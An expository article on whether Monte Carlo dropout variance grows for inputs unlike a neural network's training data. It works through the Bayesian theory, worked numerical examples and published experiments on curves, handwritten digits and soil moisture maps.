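# Does Monte Carlo dropout variance grow for inputs unlike the training data?

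## Monte Carlo dropout and the claim about unfamiliar inputs

Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) estimates the uncertainty of a neural network's predictions. The user runs the network on the same input many times, each time with a different random selection of its internal units switched off. The average of the answers is the prediction, and their spread is the uncertainty estimate. Gal and Ghahramani (2016) named the method and developed its theory in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. It is popular largely because a network already trained with dropout needs no retraining.

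Many users also expect the spread to be large for inputs unlike the training data, where the network's errors are large too, and small for typical inputs. Published experiments give conflicting results on whether it behaves this way.

### The algorithm

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and is made up of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to it (often the ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged). Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error on a set of examples with known answers, and afterwards the weights stay fixed. A forward pass computes an output from an input, layer by layer. Without dropout, the same input gives the same output on every pass.

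Dropout makes the passes random. Before each pass, every unit draws a 1 or a 0, and the list of these draws is the dropout mask. Multiplying each unit's output by its entry in the mask silences the units that drew 0. The dropout rate p is the probability of drawing 0. (Some papers, including Gal and Ghahramani's, use p for the probability that a unit stays on, so their formulas need converting.)

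Dropout began as a training method. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) describes omitting each hidden unit with probability 0.5 each time a training case is presented. This was meant to reduce overfitting, where a network fits its training examples closely but does badly on new ones. Dropout keeps a unit from depending on particular other units. Ordinarily, dropout stops after training, and the user multiplies the weights by 1 − p, where p is the probability of omitting a unit, to compensate for having more active units.

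MC dropout keeps it running:

1. Train the network with dropout in the usual way.
2. For a new input x, draw a mask, run a forward pass and record the output. Do this T times with a fresh mask each time, giving outputs ŷ₁ to ŷ_T.
3. Take their mean, ȳ = (1/T) Σ ŷ_t, as the prediction.
4. Take their variance, (1/T) Σ ŷ_t² − ȳ², as the measure of spread. This is the dropout variance.
5. In regression, where the output is a number and not a category, add a constant for noise in the observations.

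Sampling is necessary because there are too many masks to try them all. A small network with two hidden layers of 32 units each has 2⁶⁴ possible masks, about 18 billion billion. Gal and Ghahramani ran 1,000 passes to draw their plots and got reasonable estimates from 10.

The constant in step 5 is the inverse of a quantity τ, the model precision. Written with p as the dropout rate, Gal and Ghahramani's formula gives

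1/τ = 2Nλ / ((1 − p) l²)

where N is the number of training examples, λ is the weight decay (the strength of a penalty on large weights during training) and l is a length-scale, a prior assumption about how quickly the true function varies. The input x appears nowhere in it. The constant therefore widens every prediction by the same amount and cannot help to tell a familiar input from a strange one.

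In an invented example, a network predicts the monthly rent of a flat, in hundreds of euros, from its floor area. All the flats in the training data measured between 30 and 90 square metres. The two queries are flats of 60 and 250 square metres, and T is 5.

| | 60 m² (familiar) | 250 m² (unfamiliar) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass 1 | 9.8 | 24 |
| Pass 2 | 10.1 | 31 |
| Pass 3 | 10.0 | 28 |
| Pass 4 | 10.3 | 38 |
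| Pass 5 | 9.8 | 29 |
| Mean | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Dropout variance | 0.036 | 21.2 |

For the familiar flat, the squared deviations from the mean are 0.04, 0.01, 0, 0.09 and 0.04, which average 0.036. For the unfamiliar one, they are 36, 1, 4, 64 and 1, which average 21.2. The standard deviations (the square roots of these averages) are about 19 euros and 460 euros. If N is 1,000, λ is 0.0001, p is 0.2 and l is 1, the noise constant is 0.25, and adding it to each variance gives totals of 0.286 and 21.45. The unfamiliar flat still has the larger uncertainty, but the ratio drops from about 590 to 75.

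I chose these numbers to match the popular belief, but the arithmetic does not require the variance to be larger for an unfamiliar input. Five outputs of 30.1, 29.9, 30.0, 30.2 and 29.8 for the large flat would have the same mean and a variance of 0.02, which is smaller than the variance for the familiar flat. If the true rent were 4,500 euros, the prediction would be off by 1,500 euros with a standard deviation of 14 euros.

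### Epistemic uncertainty and the Gaussian process

Two neighbouring flats of 60 square metres can have different rents because rent depends on more than floor area. More data of the same kind would not remove this variation, and the uncertainty it causes is called aleatoric. Adding a few hundred large flats to the training data would, however, reduce uncertainty about the rent of the 250-square-metre flat. Uncertainty of this kind comes from lack of knowledge and is called epistemic. Dropout variance is meant to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

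Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call this split a modelling convention, since the same variability can fall on either side depending on the type of model and the features it receives. If the rent network also received the district, it could learn part of what had looked like noise.

Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, estimated both kinds of uncertainty with one network. They gave it a second output that estimates the noise variance at each input, and added the average of that estimate over the T passes to the dropout variance. The "uncertainty" a paper reports from MC dropout may therefore be the dropout variance alone or a sum that is mostly noise variance. Kendall and Gal also made the general claim that epistemic uncertainty can identify examples from outside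 the training data, while aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot.

Textbooks and applied papers present the link between dropout variance and epistemic uncertainty as standard. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) teaches that the uncertainty from MC dropout mainly represents model (epistemic) uncertainty. *Galaxy Morphology Classification* (2026) estimates epistemic uncertainty from the variance over passes, and describes that estimate as more important for inputs outside the training distribution.

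Researchers usually judge the behaviour of dropout variance against a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that puts a probability distribution directly on functions. The model depends mainly on its kernel, a formula for how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. With the commonly used squared-exponential kernel, this correlation is close to 1 for neighbouring inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. An observation therefore greatly reduces uncertainty about the function at nearby inputs but has almost no effect on uncertainty far away.

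The simplest case can be written out. Let s² be the variance before any data arrive, and suppose there is one noise-free observation. At distance d from it, the remaining variance is

s² (1 − exp(−d²/l²))

With l equal to 1, the variance is zero at the observation, 22% of s² at a distance of 0.5, 63% at 1 and 98% at 2. Beyond that it is nearly flat, so even in the model that sets the standard, uncertainty rises only to a ceiling. Once the user has fixed the kernel, the variance in Gaussian process regression depends on where the training inputs lie, not on the outputs observed there. It grows with distance because of the chosen kernel. The expectation that dropout variance would also grow with distance rests on a mathematical argument connecting dropout to Gaussian processes.

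MC dropout can also be compared with a deep ensemble, which consists of several networks trained separately from different random starts and uses their disagreement as the measure of uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg describe deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard in deep learning. In MC dropout, the masked versions of a single network share all their weights, and Gillis and Trappenberg list the high correlation among those versions as one of the method's limits.

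### Measures

Rank correlation compares two orderings by replacing each value with its rank and computing an ordinary correlation on the ranks. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no overall tendency. For example, inputs at distances 0, 1, 2 and 3 with variances 0.1, 0.2, 5 and 400 have a rank correlation of 1, because the variance rises with every increase in distance, even though it rises by uneven amounts.

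AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups, such as wrong and right predictions. It is the probability that a random member of the group to be detected scores higher than a random member of the other group, and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose three wrong predictions have variances of 5, 3 and 1, and two right ones have variances of 2 and 0.5. There are six ways to pair a wrong prediction with a right one, and the wrong one has the larger variance in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83.

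Both measures ignore scale, so multiplying every variance by 100 changes neither. Calibration does depend on scale. It is the agreement between stated uncertainty and observed error, so a calibrated method's 95% intervals contain the truth 95% of the time. A method can do well on both measures and be badly calibrated, or the reverse. If every input receives the same variance and that variance is the right size on average, the intervals can cover 95% of the test data without indicating which predictions are wrong. Calibration on familiar data is also a poor guide to how reliable the uncertainty will be on unfamiliar data because, as Gillis and Trappenberg note, a calibrated model can still be confidently wrong once the data shift.

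Classification needs one more quantity, mutual information, which measures how much the passes disagree. Each pass gives a list of probabilities, one per class, and the entropy of the list measures how evenly the probability is spread. For two classes, entropy is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when the split is even. Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged list minus the average entropy of the single lists. Suppose four passes are made over a photograph that may show a cat or a dog. If all four give 50% to each, the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 because the passes agree that the photograph is ambiguous. If two give 100% to cat and two give 100% to dog, the averaged list is still 50% each, but every single list has entropy 0, so the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

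Mutual information can miss milder disagreement between passes. If two passes give 60% cat and two give 60% dog, the favoured class changes between passes, but the mutual information is only about 0.03 bits. Gillis and Trappenberg report a published criticism that the measure can stay low when the predictions differ but each spreads its probability across the classes.

### Three relations inside one claim

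The usual statement of the belief runs several things together. *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduces MC dropout with the observation that a classification is more likely to be correct when the input closely resembles members of the training set. That is a statement about errors. The survey then presents the variance over passes as the indicator of uncertainty for a particular input, which is a statement about something else. Taken apart, the belief contains three relations:

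1. Dropout variance grows with distance from the training data.
2. Error grows with distance from the training data.
3. Dropout variance tracks error.

Fang, Shen and Kifer (2019), in *Evaluating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties of time series deep learning models*, drew nearly the same distinction. They asked whether MC dropout succeeds at predicting errors and, separately, whether its epistemic term measures similarity to the training data "as a Gaussian Process does".

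Each relation can hold where another fails. In the second set of invented outputs for the large flat, error grew with distance and the variance did not. Variance can grow without error growing if rents rise in a straight line and the network's average prediction continues that line correctly, because the masked outputs may spread out as the area increases while their mean stays right. Variance can also track error independently of distance. Kendall and Gal saw higher epistemic uncertainty on visually difficult pixels in street scenes, and a pixel can be difficult even in a familiar type of scene.

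Variance and error can both increase with distance from the training data without being positively correlated with each other, unless both relations are strong. Suppose variance and error each have a correlation of 0.6 with distance. The correlation between them can then lie between 0.6 × 0.6 − (1 − 0.6²) = −0.28 and 1. If the two correlations with distance are equal, each must exceed about 0.71 to guarantee that variance and error are positively correlated. The same bound applies to rank correlations. An experiment showing that variance grows with distance therefore doesn't establish that variance is higher where errors are larger.

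The meaning of "distance" also depends on the input. For floor area it is a difference in square metres, but for an image with thousands of pixels the right measure is in dispute. Even with a single number, an input can be far from the data in two ways. Predicting the rent of a 250-square-metre flat requires extrapolation, beyond the range of the training examples. If the training flats had measured 30 to 45 and 75 to 90 square metres, a flat of 60 would fall in an interpolation gap, an empty region with data on both sides. Researchers also speak of out-of-distribution inputs, which the process behind the training data would produce rarely or never, such as a warehouse entered into the rent network. An AUROC for separating these from ordinary inputs is a coarse test of whether variance grows with distance. It shows whether the variance is usually higher for out-of-distribution inputs, but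 not whether it rises steadily as inputs get farther from the training data.

In practice, uncertainty estimates matter for deciding when not to use a prediction. An ordinary classifier's probabilities are a weak basis for that decision because they can reach 1 for a point far from the training data, as Gal and Ghahramani illustrate. They suggest passing uncertain inputs to a human, for instance in a post office that sorts letters by zip code. Kendall and Gal cite the first death involving an assisted driving system, in May 2016, when the perception system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. If the system had assigned high uncertainty to that error, it might have made a better decision. In robotics, *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017) describes a robot that behaves more cautiously when its collision predictions are uncertain. The method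 combined dropout with bootstrapping, which trains several networks on different resamplings of the data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2018) used the same combination to detect novel scenarios, and noted earlier findings that dropout was overconfident on novel observations. All such systems compare uncertainty with a threshold, explicitly or implicitly. If variance does not grow with distance from the training data, an unfamiliar case stays below the threshold and nobody reviews it. If variance grows but does not track error, the human reviewer receives unusual cases that the network handled well, while its mistakes go unreviewed.

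One of three positions on dropout variance is that it grows for inputs unlike the training data. Fang and colleagues trained networks on soil moisture in single regions of the United States and found that the variance was smallest inside the training region and much larger far from it. They concluded that MC dropout detects dissimilarity between inputs.

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted simple invented functions and found that Monte Carlo dropout variance was roughly the same where there was training data, in gaps between the data, and beyond its range. A Gaussian process became markedly less certain in the gaps and beyond the range.

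The remaining position is that the answer depends on how the user sets up dropout. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (Verdoja and Kyrki, 2021) traces the size of the variance to the dropout rate, network size and output magnitude, and suggests that the placement of the dropout layers also matters.

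## Why the variance was expected to grow far from the data

Gal and Ghahramani connected dropout to Gaussian processes by arguing that a network trained with dropout is already an approximate Bayesian model. Gal developed the argument further in his doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016). He wanted users to be able to tell a sensible prediction from a random guess.

### Networks as distributions over functions

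An ordinary trained network has one value for each weight, so it computes one function. A Bayesian treatment starts with a probability distribution over the weights, called the prior. Each setting of the weights gives a function, so this is also a prior over functions. The data change how probable each function is, which gives the posterior. The model's uncertainty at an input is the variance of the functions' values there under the posterior. The probable functions all pass close to the observations, so their values are similar near the training examples but can differ more farther away.

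Each dropout mask also selects a function. Gal's post *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), about his thesis of the same title, illustrates this with two kinds of plot. Drawing a new mask at every input gives a jagged line, since neighbouring points come from different functions. Keeping each mask for the whole range gives a smooth curve per mask, so 20 masks give 20 curves. The dropout variance at an input is the spread of such curves at that input.

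The link to Gaussian processes is older than dropout. Research from the 1990s had shown that a network with one hidden layer and random weights becomes a Gaussian process as the number of units goes to infinity. Gal and Ghahramani noted that this limit doesn't easily carry over to finite networks, so they worked in the other direction and started from a Gaussian process with the kernel

k(x, x′) = average over w and b of σ(wx + b) σ(wx′ + b)

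Here σ is the activation function, the non-linear function that each unit applies, w is a random weight, and b is a random bias, a constant that the unit adds to its weighted sum. Averaging over K randomly drawn units instead of all possible units gives an approximate Gaussian process, which is mathematically the same model as a network with K hidden units and random weights. For more layers, Gal and Ghahramani fed the output of one Gaussian process into the kernel of the next to form a deep Gaussian process.

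The activation function appears in the kernel, so a different activation function means a different Gaussian process with a different pattern of uncertainty.

### Dropout as an approximate posterior

To predict the output y* for a new input x*, a Bayesian model averages over all settings of the weights, here written ω:

p(y* | x*, data) = ∫ p(y* | x*, ω) p(ω | data) dω

For a neural network, this posterior p(ω | data) is intractable. One of the networks in the experiments below has a single input and five hidden layers of 1,024 units, which means integrating over about 4.2 million weights. Variational inference approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution q(ω), adjusted to be as close to the posterior as possible.

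Gal and Ghahramani chose a q for which sampling is the same as applying dropout. For each unit, q has a list m of outgoing weights. A sample uses m with probability 1 − p and sets the whole list to zero with probability p. If one weight in m is 2 and p = 0.5, that weight is 2 in half of the samples and 0 in the other half, so its mean and variance are both 1. (Their full derivation puts a very narrow Gaussian around each of the two values, with a standard deviation as small as 10⁻³³, which a computer treats as a single point.) Training adjusts m, while the user fixes p in advance.

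The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Minimising the divergence between q and the posterior amounts to minimising

−∫ q(ω) log p(Y | X, ω) dω + KL(q(ω) || p(ω))

where X and Y are the training inputs and outputs, and p(ω) is the prior. The first term penalises a poor fit to the data, and the second penalises moving away from the prior. Four steps turn this expression into ordinary dropout training:

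1. Estimate the integral with one sample from q per training example. Since a sample from q is a mask, this is a forward pass with dropout.
2. Assume Gaussian noise with precision τ in the observations. The negative log-probability of an output is then τ/2 times the squared error, plus a constant.
3. Approximate the KL term. With many hidden units and a prior of length-scale l, it becomes (1 − p)l²/2 times the sum of the squared entries of m, plus a similar term for the biases and some constants.
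4. Divide everything by τN, where N is the number of training examples.

Leaving out the bias term and writing M for all the lists m together, the result is

(1/2N) Σ (yₙ − ŷₙ)² + ((1 − p)l² / 2τN) ‖M‖²

The first part is the average squared error under dropout, up to a factor of one half. The second is weight decay with strength λ = (1 − p)l²/(2τN). Solving for 1/τ gives the noise constant that MC dropout adds to its variance. Training a network with dropout and weight decay therefore fits q, even if Bayesian inference isn't the goal. Each of the T passes at prediction time uses one sample from the fitted q.

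If q is close to the posterior of a Gaussian process, and the variance of that process rises away from the data, dropout variance should rise too. The derivation guarantees neither condition. Minimising the divergence finds the best q of the chosen form, which may still be a poor match for the posterior. Gal and Ghahramani warn that variational methods underestimate uncertainty unless the true posterior has the form chosen for q.

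In a passage on calibration, Gal and Ghahramani also acknowledge the second condition, that growth depends on the user's choice of kernel. In a dropout network, the activation function and weight decay take the place of that choice. They suggest that cosine units with weight decay might be appropriate for a user who expects a smooth function and growing uncertainty. The theory therefore supports the claim of growing variance on unfamiliar inputs for networks whose activation function corresponds to a suitable kernel, but not for dropout networks in general.

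In the same passage, Gal and Ghahramani warn against reading the variance on an absolute scale, because it can increase with the magnitude of the data. A standard deviation of 5 is high if most other inputs have standard deviations between 0.2 and 2, and low if most have standard deviations between 10 and 15. They recommend ranking a new input's uncertainty against the uncertainties on the training set.

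### An argument from training

Another, simpler argument doesn't need Gaussian processes. Postels, Ferroni and colleagues (2019), in *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation*, describe dropout as noise that the network learns to compensate for during training. It learns this only for the training distribution, so the noise should affect the output more for other inputs.

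Squared error shows how this works. For a training example with true output y, the squared error averaged over all masks is

(y − ȳ)² + dropout variance

where ȳ is the mean output. If the true value is 10 and the masks give 9 and 11 equally often, the mean is exactly right but the average squared error is 1. Training can reduce that error only by making the masks agree, and so it pushes the variance down at the training inputs.

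Training doesn't directly push the variance down at unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't push it up either. Because the network uses the same weights for every input, a change that makes predictions under different dropout masks agree on the training examples may also make them agree far from the data. I think this argument is a good reason to expect some growth in variance, but it doesn't rule out a network whose variance is low everywhere.

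### Tests on curves with one input

Gal and Ghahramani tested extrapolation on measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii. The data set has about 200 points, and the only input is time. They trained networks on the earlier part of the record and had them predict values well beyond its end. The networks had 4 or 5 hidden layers of 1,024 units and dropout rates of 0.1 or 0.2. Some used ReLU units and others used tanh, an S-shaped function whose values stay between −1 and 1. They compared the networks with a Gaussian process that used a squared-exponential kernel.

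None of the models continued the periodic pattern in the data. At a marked point far past the training range, the ReLU network with dropout switched off predicted 0, which made no sense, and gave no indication of uncertainty. With MC dropout, the same network was still wrong, but the band around its prediction widened, as did the Gaussian process's band. The network's widening came from the dropout variance, since the noise constant was only about 10⁻⁵, a standard deviation of 0.003 on a plot whose vertical axis ran from −20 to 20.

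By contrast, the tanh network's uncertainty stayed bounded. This is not a defect in itself, since the variance of a squared-exponential Gaussian process also has a ceiling. But the uncertainty band was so narrow that Gal and Ghahramani drew it at eight standard deviations on either side of the mean, instead of the two they used for the other models, so that readers could see it. They attributed the difference between the activation functions to the kernels, since tanh, unlike ReLU, saturates for large inputs.

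The dropout rate seemed to matter much less. Tanh networks with rates of 0.1 and 0.2 had different uncertainties early in training but almost the same uncertainties by the end. Gal and Ghahramani took this as a sign that the dropout model was converging to the Gaussian process it approximates. However, Verdoja and Kyrki later attributed the size of the variance partly to the dropout rate.

A larger experiment in the thesis, described in the chapter *Uncertainty Quality*, separates the effect of the activation function from that of dropout. The networks had four hidden layers of 1,024 units and were trained on 5,000 noisy points along a curve. Gal combined three activation functions (ReLU and two S-shaped functions, tanh and the sigmoid) with four approximating distributions: dropout, multiplicative Gaussian noise, a Gaussian for each weight, and a mixture of two Gaussians. With ReLU units,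 uncertainty increased far from the data under all four distributions, so the growth did not require dropout. With tanh or sigmoid units, uncertainty did not increase, even with dropout.

Gal also had to switch off dropout on the input for these plots. When a network has only one input, dropping it makes the sampled function zero everywhere. At the rate of 0.1 that Gal had used in earlier blog posts, this happens in a tenth of the samples. If every other sample gives 10 at some input, the variance there is 0.1 × 0.9 × 10² = 9, even if that input lies in the middle of the training data. If the other samples give 1, the variance is 0.09. Input dropout can thus create variance that depends on the size of the output, regardless of how familiar the input is.

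To test interpolation, Gal and Ghahramani removed several segments from a reconstructed record of solar irradiance, again with about 200 points, and trained a five-layer ReLU network on the rest. Its predictions in the gaps were good, and its uncertainty correctly rose there. But *Uncertainty Quality* states that the method underestimated the uncertainty "considerably" and treats the result as a warning about variational approaches. A user who relied on the dropout intervals would have been overconfident. The Gaussian process instead gave intervals that were wider than necessary.

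In a separate test, Postels and colleagues trained a network on inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 20, with each output set to the sine of the input plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The network had three hidden layers of 100 units and one dropout layer near the output, with a dropout rate of 0.1. Over 100 passes, the standard deviation of its predictions increased for inputs outside the training range. They also calculated the spread with a formula that is exact for this network and saw the same increase, so random sampling did not cause it.

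These tests show that dropout variance can grow away from the data, but they are about the easiest tests possible. With one input, it is clear which points are far from the data, and a single plot shows the whole range. The experimenters judged growth mainly by looking at the width of a band. They did not report how variance correlated with distance or with error for any of these curves. Experiments by Djupskås and colleagues indicate that the result is not dependable even in one dimension.

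In extrapolation tests, an input's distance from the data can also be confounded with its magnitude. Gal and Ghahramani centred the carbon dioxide data, so points farther beyond the end of the record were also larger numbers. A variance that grew only with the input's magnitude would have produced the same widening band. Gaps inside the range of the data are a better test because an input there can be unfamiliar without being large. Of these experiments, only the one on solar irradiance used such gaps, and it is also the one in which dropout's uncertainty was considerably too small.

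### Scores on ordinary test data

In the original paper, Gal and Ghahramani also compared MC dropout with two other approximate Bayesian methods on ten regression data sets with between 4 and 90 inputs. They measured predictive log-likelihood, which is higher when a model gives higher probability to the true outputs. MC dropout scored higher than both methods on all ten data sets. On the Boston housing data, for example, it scored −2.46, compared with −2.57 and −2.90 for the other two methods and −2.59 for the same network with a dropout rate of zero.

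This is good evidence that MC dropout gives useful predictive distributions on familiar data, but it has little bearing on whether the variance grows far from the training data. The experimenters split each data set at random, so the test inputs came from the same source as the training inputs. Besides the dropout variance, the score depends on the accuracy of the predictions and on the noise precision τ, which Gal and Ghahramani tuned on validation data. On the Boston data, dropout reduced the typical prediction error from 3.07 to 2.97, which would have improved the score by itself.

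### The rotated digit

Gal and Ghahramani trained LeNet, a small image-recognition network, on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. They then rotated an image of the digit 1 step by step to make 12 images, and ran each through the network 100 times. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7.

Uncertainty was extremely large for the two images labelled 5. The network computes a score for each digit and converts the scores into probabilities. For these images, the score ranges of different digits overlapped, and a digit's probability could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on the mask. Gal and Ghahramani concluded that it would be unreasonable to accept the label 5 and that a person should decide. The spread was useful here because a single pass could have given the wrong digit a high probability without showing that the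 prediction was uncertain.

It is less clear whether the variance measured unfamiliarity. The spread was large where the label was changing from 1 to 7, and an image on the border between two classes can produce disagreement however common such images are in the training data. Gal and Ghahramani did not single out the last five images as uncertain, although these were the most heavily rotated and were also misclassified. A measure of distance from upright 1s should have stayed high for them. However, a heavily rotated 1 may resemble a typical 7, and so may not be far from the training data as a whole. In that case, low variance could be correct as a measure of unfamiliarity, but it would have failed to track error because the predictions were still wrong.

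The experiment also departs from the theory, which requires dropout before every layer of weights. LeNet had it only before the last one, at a rate of 0.5. The layers that turned the pixels into features were therefore the same on every pass, and the passes could differ only in the last layer. Gal and Ghahramani explain that using dropout in only some layers mixes Bayesian estimates with ordinary fixed ones.

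Gal and Ghahramani also expected the variance to grow for adversarial images, which are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. A person hardly notices the change, but it affects every pixel. They reasoned that such an image lies far from the data in such a high-dimensional space, and that "one would expect model uncertainty to increase". They left testing this prediction to future research.

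## Evidence for growth in soil moisture maps and camera images

A photograph has many thousands of inputs, and a year of daily weather has hundreds or more, so experimenters need some way to decide which examples are unfamiliar. Fang and colleagues separated examples by location, training networks on data from one part of the United States and measuring the dropout variance everywhere else. Kendall and Gal used different image collections, training on outdoor scenes and testing on indoor ones. Both groups found higher variance on the unfamiliar inputs.

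### Predicting soil moisture

Soil moisture is the fraction of the soil's volume that water occupies. NASA's Soil Moisture Active Passive (SMAP) satellite measures it in the top layer of soil, returning to each place every two or three days. In *Prolongation of SMAP to Spatio-temporally Seamless Coverage of Continental US*, Fang, Shen and Kifer (2017) trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM) to predict the satellite's measurements from weather records, fixed properties of the land and the output of a conventional soil simulation. An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads a time series step by step and, here, carries information from one day to the next. Shen, Feng and colleagues (2020), in the lecture *Recurrent networks in geosciences*, list soil texture, slope, land cover, irrigation and water table depth among the land properties.

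The 2017 paper included an easy and a hard test of predictions in new places. In the easy test, the training pixels were spread evenly over the country, so a test pixel usually had training pixels nearby. In the hard test, whole regions were missing from the training data. The later work on uncertainty used the hard type of test.

The argument connecting MC dropout to Gaussian processes relies on approximations, and Fang and colleagues saw little proof that the method detects unfamiliar inputs in practice. They presented a first test at a 2019 workshop on climate change. In the journal article that followed, *Evaluating the Potential and Challenges of an Uncertainty Quantification Method* (2020), Fang, Kifer, Lawson and Shen repeated that rigorous evidence for this ability had been lacking.

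Their network gives two measures of uncertainty. One is the standard deviation over dropout passes, σ_mc. The other, σ_x, comes from a second output that estimates noise, like Kendall and Gal's. The combined uncertainty is

σ_comb² = σ_mc² + σ_x²

The first experiment covered the whole country and tested the model on a new year, not new places. Fang and colleagues trained the model on satellite data from April 2015 to April 2016 and tested it on the third year. They used the second year to choose a single dropout rate for the whole country, 0.6, so that the uncertainty matched the size of the actual errors.

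In that third year, σ_comb and the errors were high in roughly the same places. Both were larger in the East than in the West. Errors peaked in the forests of the Northeast and Northwest, where water in the vegetation disturbs the satellite's signal and frozen ground leaves fewer days of training data. The calibration curve was close to the ideal straight line.

This is a good result for the combined measure. Choosing the dropout rate could set the overall size of the uncertainty, but one number for the whole country could not have produced the match from place to place. The result is much weaker evidence about dropout variance. The test used the same pixels as training, two years later, and training had fitted σ_x to the errors at those pixels. The network could have learned to predict a larger σ_x in forests because they are hard to predict, and this noise term could have produced most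 of the correlation by itself. For example, if σ_x is 0.05 at some pixel and σ_mc is 0.01, the combined uncertainty is 0.051, and dropout supplies about 4% of the variance.

Fang and colleagues used the unbiased root-mean-square error, which ignores any constant offset between prediction and observation. A network whose predictions are too wet by the same amount every day would have an error of zero. The measure is reasonable for studying day-to-day changes, but a constant offset is one of the likelier mistakes for a network in an unfamiliar climate.

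### Eighteen training regions

For the second experiment, Fang and colleagues divided the country into its 18 major river-basin regions, trained a separate model on each region and applied it to the others. This time they mapped σ_mc alone, without the noise term. It was smallest inside the training region, somewhat larger in neighbouring regions and much larger farther away.

No input directly represented location, so the network could not have produced these maps just by reacting to unusually large or small latitudes and longitudes. The pattern had to come through the weather and land properties. Soil and climate change gradually across a continent, so a neighbouring region usually resembles the training region more than a distant one does. Fang and colleagues concluded that the network had learned this similarity from the data.

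Mapping the variance made the result visible without the need to decide how much differences in daily rainfall, temperature, radiation, soil texture and slope should each count towards the distance between two places. The maps also show more than one degree of unfamiliarity, and the variance kept rising beyond the neighbouring regions.

The best feature of the design is that it rotates the training region, so each region is familiar to one model and new to 17 others. If north-eastern forests produced high variance in any network, because their data are noisy or their soil is wet, variance would also be high there for the model trained in the Northeast. The low-variance area in the maps moves with the training region, which fixed differences between regions cannot explain. Gal and Ghahramani's carbon dioxide experiment had no comparable control.

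The workshop paper presents this result only as maps and a one-sentence description. It does not report the correlation between σ_mc and distance, how many of the 18 models followed the pattern, or how large the exceptions were. Most of the unfamiliar regions probably required extrapolation, because they had more rain, less rain or colder winters than anywhere in the training region. The experiment does not show what the variance does in an interpolation gap.

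### From nearness to similarity

Distance on a map is sometimes a poor proxy for similarity of inputs. The two sides of a mountain range can have very different rainfall. The forests of the Northeast and Northwest share dense vegetation and frozen winters, even though they are on opposite sides of the continent. If dropout variance measures similarity of inputs, a model trained in one of these forests should be less uncertain about the other than about a desert at the same distance. The workshop paper does not examine such exceptions, which would be better evidence than the geographic pattern itself because they separate the effect of input similarity from that of distance.

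According to the 2020 article's abstract, the dropout term "clearly acted as a detector for physiographic dissimilarity", meaning differences in features such as terrain and soil rather than distance in kilometres. Such differences are more relevant to a user than distance, although any measure of them depends on which features it includes and how it weights them.

Errors also need not increase with geographic distance. *Multi-Model Ensemble and Reservoir Computing for River Discharge Prediction in Ungauged Basins* (2025) reports a test on 87 river basins in Japan, 17 of which were treated as having no measurements. Models trained only on basins from one part of the country could predict these 17 about as accurately as models trained on randomly chosen basins, provided that the training basins shared the essential climate and hydrology of the targets. The study did not use MC dropout, but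 it shows that predictions for distant places can be accurate. An uncertainty estimate that rose with geographic distance alone would wrongly mark those predictions as unreliable.

We cannot tell from the soil moisture maps whether dropout variance does better, because the workshop paper reports no prediction errors outside the training regions. The comparison was possible in principle, since the satellite had measured soil moisture there too. The paper gives evidence that combined uncertainty tracks error in the training regions a year or two later and that dropout variance grows outside those regions, but not that dropout variance tracks error there.

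According to the 2020 abstract, the method gave a good estimate of predictive error if the researchers tuned a setting and the training data were representative. The second condition fails for unfamiliar inputs, because the training data do not represent them.

When training and test data differed in character, the noise term could be misled. This is unsurprising, since σ_x is an output of the network like any other, and training corrects it only where there are training data. The consequence can be awkward for someone who uses the combined uncertainty. Take the pixel from before, with σ_x = 0.05 and σ_mc = 0.01, and a combined value of 0.051. Suppose that in a distant region the dropout term triples to 0.03, as the affirmative view predicts, while the noise term wrongly drops to 0.02. The combined uncertainty there is 0.036. It has fallen by almost a third, even though the part that should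 detect unfamiliar inputs worked. (These values are invented.)

In a separate 2019 conference abstract, Fang and colleagues proposed that the dropout term would reveal when the training data were unrepresentative, so the user would know not to trust the noise term. This is sensible advice for anyone who keeps the two terms apart. However, both the abstract and the journal article report that the terms do not measure separate things, which would make the advice harder to follow.

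The two publications explain the overlap differently. In the 2019 abstract, the noise term picks up some epistemic uncertainty because the network learns to assign more noise to cases that differ from most of its training data. The 2020 article adds that noise in the data makes the network's weights less certain, which raises the dropout term. This second explanation is the bigger problem for the maps, because high dropout variance in a place may partly reflect noisy measurements of similar places in the training data rather than a lack of similar places. The rotation of regions limits how much of the pattern this effect could explain, but does not remove it from any single map.

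A newer environmental study found a similar pattern but leaves the main question open. *Role-Aware Conditional Inference for Spatiotemporal Ecosystem Carbon Flux Prediction* (2026) applied MC dropout, with a rate of 0.1 and 50 passes, to an LSTM and a new type of network, both of which predict the exchange of carbon between land and air. The uncertainty bands widened around sharp peaks in emissions and other periods that were hard to fit, and stayed narrow over steadier stretches. The researchers interpreted this as uncertainty concentrating where the predictions were less skilful. But the bands could also have widened at the peaks because the outputs were larger there. The LSTM's standard deviation averaged about 11% of the size of the flux over the test data, and if that ratio were constant, the bands would widen at every peak, whether the conditions were strange or ordinary. The study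 did not repeat the experiment of training in one region and mapping the variance in all the others.

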